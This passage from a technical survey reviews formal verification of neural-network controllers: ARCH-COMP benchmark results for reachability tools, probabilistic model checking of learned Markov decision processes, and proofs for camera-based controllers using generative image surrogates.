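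The shape of the enclosure adds its own error, called the wrapping effect. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If each turn is applied to the previous box and the result is boxed again, then after eight turns the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. Tools therefore use more flexible shapes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach describe the plant's states with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that contains the remaining error.

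Tools that compute tighter enclosures can split the starting box into fewer pieces. In 2025, the tool NNV split the starting box into 1,400 pieces to verify a two-variable pendulum, while JuliaReach needed 12.

### Eight editions

In the first edition, three tools attempted five benchmarks and verified fewer than two each on average (Manzanas Lopez, 2024). Three years later, CORA could prove or refute the requirement in all but one of ten benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). In 2023, every tool ran on the same hardware for the first time (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). The table's rows up to 2024 show earlier results, and its last two rows describe the current state.

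| Year | Tools | Benchmarks | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (history) | 3 | 5 | Fewer than two benchmarks verified per tool |
| 2020 (history) | 4 | 7 | Two more benchmarks |
| 2021 (history) | 3 | 7 | JuliaReach joins |
| 2022 (history) | 4 | 10 | CORA settles all but one benchmark |
| 2023 (history) | 3 | 10 | CORA leaves only spacecraft docking open |
| 2024 (history) | 5 | 12 | Robot navigation and CartPole added, some older requirements made harder |
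| 2025 | 5 | 12 | CORA verifies one more controller |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | Results essentially unchanged |

The largest plants had 12 state variables in every edition from 2022 to 2026. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks when no plant is attached.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) kept the 12 benchmarks of 2024 in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and Sasaki and colleagues kept them again. The problems have therefore not grown since 2022 partly because of the organisers' choice. The largest problem posed in the competition has twelve variables, and the tools might be able to handle more. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer plants.

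The tools have become faster. CORA's time on a 12-variable quadrotor fell from 358 seconds in 2023 to 30 seconds in 2025. In 2026, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### The 2026 results

The four tools in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, all running on a server with a 64-core processor. Some benchmarks come in several versions, with different controllers or starting speeds. Of 23 versions, CORA proved 13 in full, refuted seven, proved one for a smaller starting box and left two open. CROWN-Reach attempted 22, proving 14 and refuting seven. The table shows the versions on which the tools' results differ most, and two easy ones. A time in the table means the tool proved the requirement for the whole starting box.

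| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Satellite-style attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller box only |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | unknown |
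| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | smaller box only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | smaller box only |

The developers tune their tools' settings separately for each benchmark. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez proposed comparing the tools on unseen benchmarks without this tuning, which would better show how they perform on a new system.

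### The quadrotor

Of the two 12-variable systems, the tools have proved a requirement only for the quadrotor. The other, an airplane, violates its requirement, which a single run is enough to show. JuliaReach found a run that starts from a corner of the box of initial states and violates the requirement within seven control periods.

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, made up of three position coordinates, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there, over a five-second horizon. Each position coordinate and velocity starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero. The set of starting states therefore has only six dimensions, and the proof doesn't cover a quadrotor that starts even slightly tilted.

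CORA followed the whole box as one set and finished in 33 seconds. In 2023, straight-line bounds on every neuron had been too imprecise, and the proof succeeded only after CORA refined the bounds for some neurons.

CROWN-Reach cut the box into 1,024 pieces by dividing each position coordinate into eight slices and one of the velocities into two. It processed the pieces in parallel and took almost an hour. Eight slices in all six dimensions would have made 262,144 pieces.

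JuliaReach wasn't precise enough to verify the full box. It proved the requirement in 10 seconds for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, a box 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, with 10⁻¹² of the original volume. Covering the rest with boxes of this size, at the same speed, would take about 300,000 years of computing. The three results come from the same plant, network and requirement, so the difference between half a minute and 300,000 years comes from how tightly each tool encloses the states.

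### When four variables are harder than twelve

CartPole has four variables: the position and speed of a cart, and the angle and rotation rate of a pole balanced on it. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so there are 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Between the eighth and tenth seconds, the position, angle and rotation rate must all stay within 0.001 of zero. Every step adds error, and the target leaves almost no room for it. Sasaki and colleagues also suggest that most tools fail because of the high control frequency.

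CORA verified CartPole in 227 seconds for a box with 40% of the original width in each dimension, or 2.6% of the volume. If the rest of the box were equally easy, 81 such runs would cover the full box in about five hours. In 2024 the statistical tool GoTube verified the full box in 40 seconds, but with only 90% confidence. GoTube encloses the sampled runs separately at each time step, so errors don't build up from one step to the next. Manzanas Lopez cautions that it may not be fair to compare GoTube with the sound tools.

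The docking benchmark has four variables too, and its plant is linear, the simplest kind. A spacecraft approaching another must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. No sound tool has verified it for the full box in any year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. But CORA's developers report that the enclosure itself explodes over time, although the simulated runs look stable.

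The starting box also leaves very little margin. At its corner nearest the target, the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a 2% error in the enclosure is enough to make the proof fail. When JuliaReach halves the range of starting velocities, the highest speed drops to 0.198 and the proof takes 7 seconds. This smaller box has a quarter of the original volume, while the largest box JuliaReach verified in 2023 had only four millionths of the original volume. Progress on docking is therefore not visible in the verdict "unknown".

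### Training a controller to be easy to verify

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make verification easier. A robot with four state variables must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. For the robust controller, training replaced each state with a small set of states around it and adjusted the weights based on the network's outputs over the whole set.

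A network trained this way should react less sharply to small changes in the state, which makes its outputs easier to bound. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the standard one, because that one required repeated splitting. CROWN-Reach used 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach could verify the robust controller but not the standard one, and the same was true of NNV in 2025.

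Both controllers meet the requirement, so the training only reduced the computation needed to prove it. GoTube took the same 5 seconds for each controller in 2024, as expected for a method that doesn't pass enclosures from step to step. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of small networks on one task.

A more direct approach is to include the size of the enclosure in the training objective. The immrax tool lets a training program compute how each weight affects the enclosure and adjust the weights accordingly. The same could be tried on a learned dynamics model, but the model also has to match the real system. If the real dynamics change sharply, as when a robot's hand touches an object, training for small enclosures could make the predictions worse.

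### What the record implies for learned dynamics

In all these benchmarks, the network is the controller and the plant is a short list of exact equations. In a learned world model, the plant is also a network, often much larger than these controllers. The docking controller has about 67,000 weights, while world models can have millions. The memory of one DreamerV3 implementation has 512 entries, compared with 12 variables in the quadrotor's state.

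Many learned models predict the next state directly, so a tool doesn't have to solve differential equations for them. But a proof about the real system must also allow for the model's prediction error at every step. In the tank example, where differences halve every minute, an extra error of 1 centimetre in either direction widens the final enclosure from 4 to 8 centimetres. If differences doubled at every step, an error of 1 centimetre per step would grow to more than 10 metres in ten steps.

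In 2024 Manzanas Lopez raised the possibility of adding neural ODEs, differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network. These would have tested learned dynamics directly, but the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks don't include any.

The single pendulum shows that changing the timing in a model can reverse the verdict. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that the controller meets the requirement when the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds. The version of immrax in the competition can only handle a network that reacts continuously, and it finds a run of that model that violates the requirement. Both results are correct for their own models. A learned model could easily contain larger errors than this difference in timing.

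The results also cover much less of the state space than a finite abstraction would. The competition tests VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, with an initial altitude difference between 129 and 133 feet, four possible climb rates and a horizon of ten seconds. CORA settles each case in at most about 0.2 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's grid for the same kind of system took 5.5 processor-hours, but it covered the whole range of encounters with no time limit. The competition tools fix how the pilot responds to each instruction, although the original requirement allows several responses.

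In 2025 and 2026, work outside the competition has handled longer state vectors with unknown or learned dynamics, but with weaker guarantees or fewer independent variables. The largest examples are Reed and colleagues' robot, which has 26 variables but only two independent ones, and Nath and colleagues' tubes, which cover 24 latent variables with a statistical guarantee.

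## How large a learned Markov decision process a model checker can handle

Given a finite MDP, a probabilistic model checker computes the highest or lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a chosen set of states. One computation covers all starting states. The best-known checkers are PRISM, Storm and mcsta, which is part of the Modest Toolset. They can handle very large models if each state has only a few possible successors. In a learned model, every state can usually follow every other, so a model with far fewer states fills a computer's memory.

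### Value iteration on three states

Suppose a water tank is low, full or dry, and a run ends once the tank is full or dry. While it is low, an operator chooses one of two pump settings each minute:

| Setting | Tank becomes full | Tank runs dry | Tank stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

To find the probability of running dry, value iteration gives the dry state the value 1 and the other two 0. It then updates the low state in repeated sweeps. For each action, it multiplies each successor's probability by its current value and adds the results. It keeps the lowest total to find the safest policy, or the highest to find the riskiest.

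In the first sweep, the gentle setting gives 0.01 and the hard one gives 0.20, so the lowest value is 0.01. The second sweep gives 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.019 and the third gives 0.0271. The values approach 0.1, so the tank runs dry 10% of the time under the safest policy, which always uses the gentle setting. Under the riskiest policy, which uses the hard setting, it runs dry 20% of the time.

Many tools stop when a sweep changes the values by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the example stops after 23 sweeps at 0.091, with an error almost nine times the threshold. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that this problem also affects practical benchmarks. Its method also computes the probability that a run is still undecided, which limits the error. In the example, this probability is 8.9% after 23 sweeps. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) found in *The Probabilistic Model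 Checker Storm* that such safeguards often add negligible time.

If every state can follow every other, the work in each sweep of value iteration grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes. The number of sweeps can be exponential in the worst case. In practice, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), value iteration often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming solvers, even though those solvers are guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

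### What the tools can hold

An explicit model checker lists every transition with a nonzero probability, so its memory use grows with the number of transitions. A symbolic one stores them in a decision diagram. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game both ways. The game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and the diagram stores the transitions in only 946 nodes.

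Even so, most tools now use explicit storage internally, according to Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), who also note that some models have no concise symbolic description. Their paper, *UMB*, introduces a common file format for explicit models.

Memory is the usual limit for explicit storage. Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 benchmark problems with limits of 12 GB and 30 minutes. The explicit engine solved 73, ran out of memory on 16 and ran out of time on three. It gave wrong answers on the other four. When Storm chose the engine automatically, it solved 84.

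More memory helps considerably. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compared only how well tools build the complete state space, using a machine with 128 GB of memory. Of the 204 models that at least one tool could build in 30 minutes, Storm's explicit engine built 202 and the Modest Toolset built 194.

The table shows some of the largest models that these tools have checked completely. The first, from the 2024 comparison, is a game, which is an MDP with a second player. In *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) checked the other three on a computer with 8 GB of memory.

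| Model | States | Tool and storage | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-navigation game | 17 million | PRISM-games, symbolic | 8 GB limit | 111 seconds |
| Consensus among eight processes | 195 million | PRISM, symbolic | 0.4 GB | 50 minutes |
| Wireless network protocol | 1.7 billion | mcsta, explicit on disk | 3 GB | 6.9 hours |
| Data-transfer protocol with a deadline | 3.6 billion | mcsta, explicit on disk | 2 GB | under 8 hours |

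To save memory, mcsta splits the states into groups, keeps them on disk and loads a few at a time. This works well for the data-transfer protocol because time only moves forward, so the groups can be processed in order. In the consensus protocol, values travel back and forth through all the groups, and mcsta failed to finish within 12 hours. None of the methods could check a network protocol with 2.6 billion states on the same computer.

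People wrote all these models by hand from the rules of a protocol or game, and each state has few possible outcomes. The consensus model has about seven per state, counting all actions. The data-transfer protocol's 3.6 billion states took 30 GB of disk space after compression, or about 8 bytes per state.

Newer hardware mainly saves time. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) presents a checker that runs the sweeps on a graphics card and outperforms Storm and PRISM on larger models.

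### Why learned transition tables are dense

Neural networks usually produce probabilities with a softmax or sigmoid function, whose output is never exactly zero. Every state can then follow every other, so the transition table has an entry for each action and each ordered pair of states.

A dense transition table for 16,384 states (14 bits) and three actions has 805 million entries, which take 6.4 GB at 8 bytes each. The consensus protocol reaches that many entries only at about 115 million states. With 2²⁰ states, or about a million, the dense table takes 8.8 TB for each action. Each additional bit quadruples its size, and the categorical part of DreamerV2's latent state has 160 bits. The 30 GB that held 3.6 billion states of the data-transfer protocol would hold a dense table for about 35,000 states with three actions.

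*Inside madupite* (2025) describes a solver that spreads dense MDPs over many computers. Its benchmarks have 100 actions, and the laptop version failed when the transition table reached 74 GiB. The paper lists this model at 1,000 states, but 74 GiB at 8 bytes per entry corresponds to about 10,000 states.

Decision diagrams save little memory here. A diagram that stores probabilities needs a separate end node for each distinct value, and a trained network can give almost every pair of states its own value. Recomputing the probabilities in every sweep would avoid storing them, but with a million states and three actions, each sweep involves 3.3 trillion probabilities, which takes nearly an hour at a billion per second.

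Another option is to keep only the 100 most likely successors for each state and action. The million-state model would then fit in about 5 GB, including the index of each successor. To keep the result sound, the checker would have to treat the discarded probability as leading to failure. If the discarded probability is 0.1% per step, it adds up to 18% over 200 steps.

A table estimated by counting observed transitions is sparse from the start, but like any model built from samples, it can omit a dangerous transition.

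A compact alternative is to predict each bit of the next state independently, which takes 14 probabilities per state and action instead of 16,384. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) gives an example of how this can fail. The system moves to a goal state with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. One bit marks the goal and another marks unsafe states, so each of these bits is 1 with probability 1/2. A model that treats them as independent assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both the goal and unsafe, which does not exist. Delgrange and colleagues therefore let each bit depend on the bits before it, which captures these relationships but still leaves the table dense.

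### Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs

Delgrange and colleagues start with a trained reinforcement learning policy and an environment whose equations they treat as unknown. An encoder turns each continuous state into a latent state, which is a string of bits. Some of these bits are labels, such as "unsafe", that are copied from the environment and so contain no encoding error. Training also produces a transition network for the latent states and a simplified policy that acts on them.

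The training objective includes the transition error itself, which is the average Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution over next latent states and the distribution obtained by encoding the real next state. The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. After training, sampling gives a high-confidence upper bound on the transition error.

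Delgrange and colleagues checked the probability of failure before the end of an episode in five standard control tasks:

| Task | State variables | Latent states | Actions in the latent model | Bound on transition error | What counts as failure | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 2 | 0.40 | Unsafe position or angle | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.38 | Goal not reached | 0 |
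| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 3 | 0.65 | Goal not reached | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 3 | 0.13 | Unsafe position or angle | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 3 | 0.54 | Safe region not reached and held | 0.035 |

They wrote their own value-iteration program to work with the neural encoding of the latent states. It multiplies the value by a discount factor of 0.99 at each step, so a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 instead of 1. The undiscounted probability of failure can therefore be higher than the figures in the last column.

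These computations are exact enough for the latent model, but the guarantee linking them to the real environment is very weak. If L is the bound on the transition error and γ is the discount factor, the discounted failure probabilities of a real state and its latent counterpart differ on average by at most

γL / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 13 for LunarLander and 64 for Acrobot. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so neither bound is informative. To guarantee an average difference of at most 0.05, L would have to be about 0.0005, which is 260 times smaller than the best value in the table.

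The guarantee is also an average over the states the policy usually visits. Delgrange and colleagues' bound on the difference in behaviour between two particular states with the same code grows as the policy visits either state less often, so it is loosest for rare states, which often matter most for safety.

The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. In LunarLander, the expected discounted reward computed in the latent model differed from the measured value by only 0.04, with rewards scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step. But a model can predict the average reward well and still be wrong about rare crashes.

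Even moderate errors can matter a lot in the board game. With a fair die, the best policy wins 63% of the time. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, which can shift at most 8% of the probability on any throw. Over a game of about 21 rounds, the best achievable winning probability can then be anywhere from 43% to 80%. By comparison, a transition error of 0.13 means that 13% of the probability goes to the wrong states in an average step, if any two different latent states count as one unit apart.

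In these five tasks, model error therefore limited what could be concluded before memory did. A 6.4 GB table fits on an ordinary computer, but the model's bounds are so loose that an exact answer about the model doesn't establish that the real system is safe.

For Nazeri and colleagues' planar robot, a larger MDP with 810,000 states, the main cost was the 182 billion samples rather than memory.

### Checking only what a policy can reach

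A system usually runs a single policy, so an engineer may not need to check every action. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the model while querying the neural policy. Starting from the initial state, the tool adds only the successors of the policy's action at each state it reaches. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices left, and Storm then checks it.

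This can remove most of a hand-written model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes it as making verification possible even when the full MDP is too large to analyse. The result applies only to the policy checked, so the policy must be checked again after any further training.

The saving nearly disappears if the transition table is dense, because one step from the initial state can lead to every other state and the tool has to build them all. For 16,384 states and three actions, fixing the policy reduces the table from 6.4 GB to 2.1 GB. For a million states, the table still takes 8.8 TB with the policy fixed.

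*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. A policy that uses a softmax function gives every action a positive probability, so every state reachable in the full MDP remains reachable.

The method also needs an existing MDP. The sepsis study uses a benchmark MDP derived from about 17,000 patient records, and the neural network supplies only the treatment policy. COOL-MC adds clinically meaningful labels to the states, so the specification is less of an obstacle than the MDP's accuracy. An outcome that affects one patient in 10,000 has an 18% chance of not appearing in 17,000 records.

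*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* lists two problems. Methods that construct provably correct policies need explicit finite models and a computationally demanding exhaustive search. Current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. These assumptions can fail when, for example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor later chooses a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, although the training data contain no forklift traffic from there.

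The paper proposes that a language model write the world model as a program in PRISM's language. Storm would check the program, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise it. The program could have few outcomes per action, like the hand-written protocols with hundreds of millions of states that tools can check. The engineer would still need to bound the program's error.

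## What has been verified when the controller sees images

The controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks read exact state variables, such as position and speed. Many robots and vehicles rely on a camera instead, so their networks have to infer the state from pixels. Since 2021, researchers have proved safety for a few small camera-based systems with two to four physical variables.

### Why nobody partitions pixel space

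A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels contains 128 brightness values. A grid that divides each value into two intervals, dark and light, has 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that handled a billion cells a second would need about 10²² years to process them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so the same division gives more than 10⁹²⁴ cells.

Almost all of these cells contain noise that no camera would record, but nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems with a perception surrogate, a generative network that produces the image a camera would see from a given state. Its inputs are the state and a few latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same state,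 such as how visible the painted centre line is.

The generated image is the controller's input, so the two networks form one network that maps a few numbers to a control action. The engineer then divides only the physical state into cells and follows Julian and Kochenderfer's approach to collision avoidance, except that the verifier must also account for all permitted latent values. The resulting abstraction covers every image the surrogate can generate.

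### Aircraft taxiing

Katz and colleagues tested a network that steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres a second. The state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error. They recorded 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. They then trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator, because verifiers handle that type of network better. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, the two state variables and two latent variables, instead of 128 pixels.

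The abstraction has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. The analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably can't turn in time. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

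The generator produced flawed images at extreme latent values, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8, which also removed some images from the proof. To check what the generator could still produce, they used a verifier to find the closest image it could generate to each training image. This measures how well the generator covers recorded images, but not how well it covers conditions that nobody recorded.

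### Emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the method's false alarms to two kinds of lost information. The method computes a range of actions for each cell without tracking which action goes with which state, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. To round less often, they joined the equations of motion to the network and unrolled two or three control steps into one larger network. This shrank the region where the taxiing aircraft settles from 661 cells to 240. Computing time rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 hours with two.

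They also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance from the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres a second. A 100 × 100 grid divides this state space into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. A GAN generates a 32 × 32 greyscale image for each distance, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second.

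Rounding to whole cells causes large errors here because the car moves so little between steps. In the slowest row of cells, it travels at most 1.5 centimetres in each step of a twentieth of a second. But once it crosses a cell boundary, the abstraction allows it to be anywhere in the next 60 centimetres, at any speed in the row. In the abstraction, a car that starts 60 metres away and almost at rest can therefore reach the obstacle after 100 such steps, so one-step analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe.

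Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. Unrolling further made the network impractically large. Slowing the controller to 10 decisions a second reduced the undecided share to 7.4%, with slightly more crashes. At that rate, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours. A colour version with attention layers took 3,609 GPU-hours and left 7.8% undecided. Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two state variables.

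### Surrogates that draw one image per state

A GAN's latent variables loosen the bounds, because the verifier has to account for every image they can produce at every step. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, using a network that generates exactly one 96 by 96 greyscale image for each state. Training penalises generated images that make the controller act differently than it does on the real image.

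"World model" means something narrower here than elsewhere in this field. The network generates an image of the current view from a known state, and the equations of motion give the next state. The proofs therefore cover learned perception and a learned controller, but no learned dynamics.

Geng and colleagues tested their method on standard control tasks over 20 steps. In CartPole, they divided a small range of starting positions and angles into 3,600 cells. In 2.3 hours on 64 processor cores, the method proved success for 85% of the cells in which all sampled runs succeeded. Adding a conformal margin for the difference between surrogate and real runs cut that share to 13%, because small errors grow quickly in an unstable system. For MountainCar, which is less sensitive to errors, the share fell only from 96% to 94%.

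A revised version of the paper reports results for systems with four state variables. The revised method splits each box along one variable at a time, chosen by how much the controller's actions diverge along it. After 800 seconds, this left 8% of the starting set undecided for CartPole, compared with 27% for uniform splitting. For a braking task that treats brake strength and natural deceleration as extra variables, it left 56% undecided, compared with 87%. The starting sets were small, though, and the camera's view depended on only two of the four variables.

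Geng and colleagues also measured what makes the enclosures too wide. On average, the drawing network and the controller together caused between 67% and 78% of the excess width, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the largest boxes, the networks' share was between 83% and 96%. Better methods for known physics would therefore address only the smaller part of the excess.

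### A surrogate designed for the verifier

A surrogate without latent variables can't represent changes in light or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds latent variables back, each tied to a physical quantity. For a colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can judge whether a range of sun heights is wide enough, but not a range of GAN noise, because a noise value such as 0.01 corresponds to no particular condition.

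The proof allows the sun's height to change at every step, even from noon to the horizon in a twentieth of a second. This is sound, but it makes the proof harder than real driving requires.

The image generator starts with a linear layer that turns the state into 32 maps of 4 by 4 values. Three stages then each double the resolution, bringing it to 32 by 32. The latent variable rescales and shifts the last set of maps and the finished image, so the state determines the geometry of the scene and the sun changes only its appearance. Each stage uses batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed rescaling after training. The common alternative, layer normalisation, divides by a number that depends on the input, and verifiers can bound that division only loosely.

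The sun's effect involves multiplying two varying quantities. If x lies between a and b, and y between c and d, then (x − a)(y − c) can't be negative, so

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

Three similar products give another lower bound and two upper bounds. For example, if the sun scales a value between 0 and 1 by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, these bounds are always within 0.05 of the true product.

The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. On images from simulated drives not used in training, it scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The GAN that Cai and colleagues used, which has 3.86 million parameters, scored 0.49. The colour model's typical pixel error is still 12% of the full brightness range.

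**The five analyses.** Akinwande and colleagues combine several methods to decide each cell:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random starts and marks the whole cell unsafe if any of them crashes.
2. Forward analysis encloses the reachable states step by step until the car has stopped.
3. Adaptive refinement tightens the bounds and splits the cell, usually into at most 6 × 6 pieces.
4. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps at once, as Cai and colleagues did.
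5. Backward analysis finds the states that could still lead to a collision, and shows that the car can't be in any of them.

They applied the procedure to the greyscale benchmark with the original GAN and to the colour benchmark with their own surrogate. In both cases they used the faster controller, which makes 20 decisions a second.

| Cells decided by | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
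| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The greyscale run decided every cell in 1,043 GPU-hours. The first 80% of the cells took about 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took about 880. The colour run has decided 82% of its cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all the rest have not been analysed yet. If compute time follows the same pattern, the full colour run will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

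Backward analysis may have decided so many cells because, under the benchmark's equations, the simulated car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking. From a speed of v, it therefore stops within about v²/5.06 metres, or 20 metres at 10 metres a second. It would stop in time from about 3,776 cells whatever the camera shows. Backward analysis decided almost exactly that number in the greyscale version, so probably only the other 2,762 greyscale proofs depend on the images. If the colour run verified the same cells, only about 900 of its 4,677 safe cells needed the controller to brake at all.

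The colour result replaces the original benchmark's attention network with a convolutional network to estimate the distance. Attention layers, which are standard in large models, multiply quantities that both depend on the image, and bounding them efficiently remains an open problem. Akinwande and colleagues allotted 10 GPU-hours to each of three distance estimators, starting from the same block of difficult cells.

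| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate estimator takes about 12 times as much compute per cell as the convolutional one. At that ratio, the colour benchmark would take about 43,000 GPU-hours instead of the projected 3,600.

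All these proofs concern drawn images, not camera images. Akinwande and colleagues have no formal bound on the difference between the two, and they don't claim that their proofs hold against rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Ma and colleagues state that such a bound would have to place every real image within a distance ε of some image the surrogate can draw. A verifier could then widen each drawing by ε so that the proof covers the real images. But ε must hold for every real image, which no set of test images can establish. A large ε would also make the bounds on the controller's actions very wide.

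Ma and colleagues also worked with real images, tuning a surrogate on 400 hand-labelled photographs from a miniature city where a one-tenth-scale car had to stay in its lane. The verifier's images were still no larger than in the taxiing task.

### What a third and fourth variable would cost

The greyscale braking result averages about 0.1 GPU-hour per cell. If that cost stayed the same and each further variable also needed 100 slices, the totals would be:

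| State variables | Cells | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1 million | 100,000 | 4 days |
| 4 | 100 million | 10 million | 14 months |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 11,000 years |

A second moving car, with its own distance and speed, would already bring the braking benchmark to four variables.

These figures could be much too high. Some variables need far fewer than 100 slices, and with ten slices each, a third and fourth variable would multiply the number of cells by 100 in total instead of 10,000. Geng and colleagues' four-variable CartPole run needed about 12,000 verifier calls, far fewer than 100 million, to decide 92% of its small starting set. Tighter enclosures could also replace many cells with a single set, as CORA's did for the 12-variable quadrotor. Concentrating on the hard cells along the boundary between safe and unsafe states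 would help less, because their number still grows about 100-fold with each variable.

They could also be too low, because the computing time per cell is likely to rise. Splitting a difficult cell into six pieces along each variable gives 36 pieces with two variables and 1,296 with four. The colour benchmark is already projected to take 0.36 GPU-hours per cell, and an attention network would take longer. Fog, rain and other traffic would add latent variables. The verifiers currently leave the latent ranges mostly undivided, but if wider ranges made the bounds too loose, engineers would have to divide them too, and each would then increase the number of cells as another state variable would.

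### Programs extracted from video, without a proof

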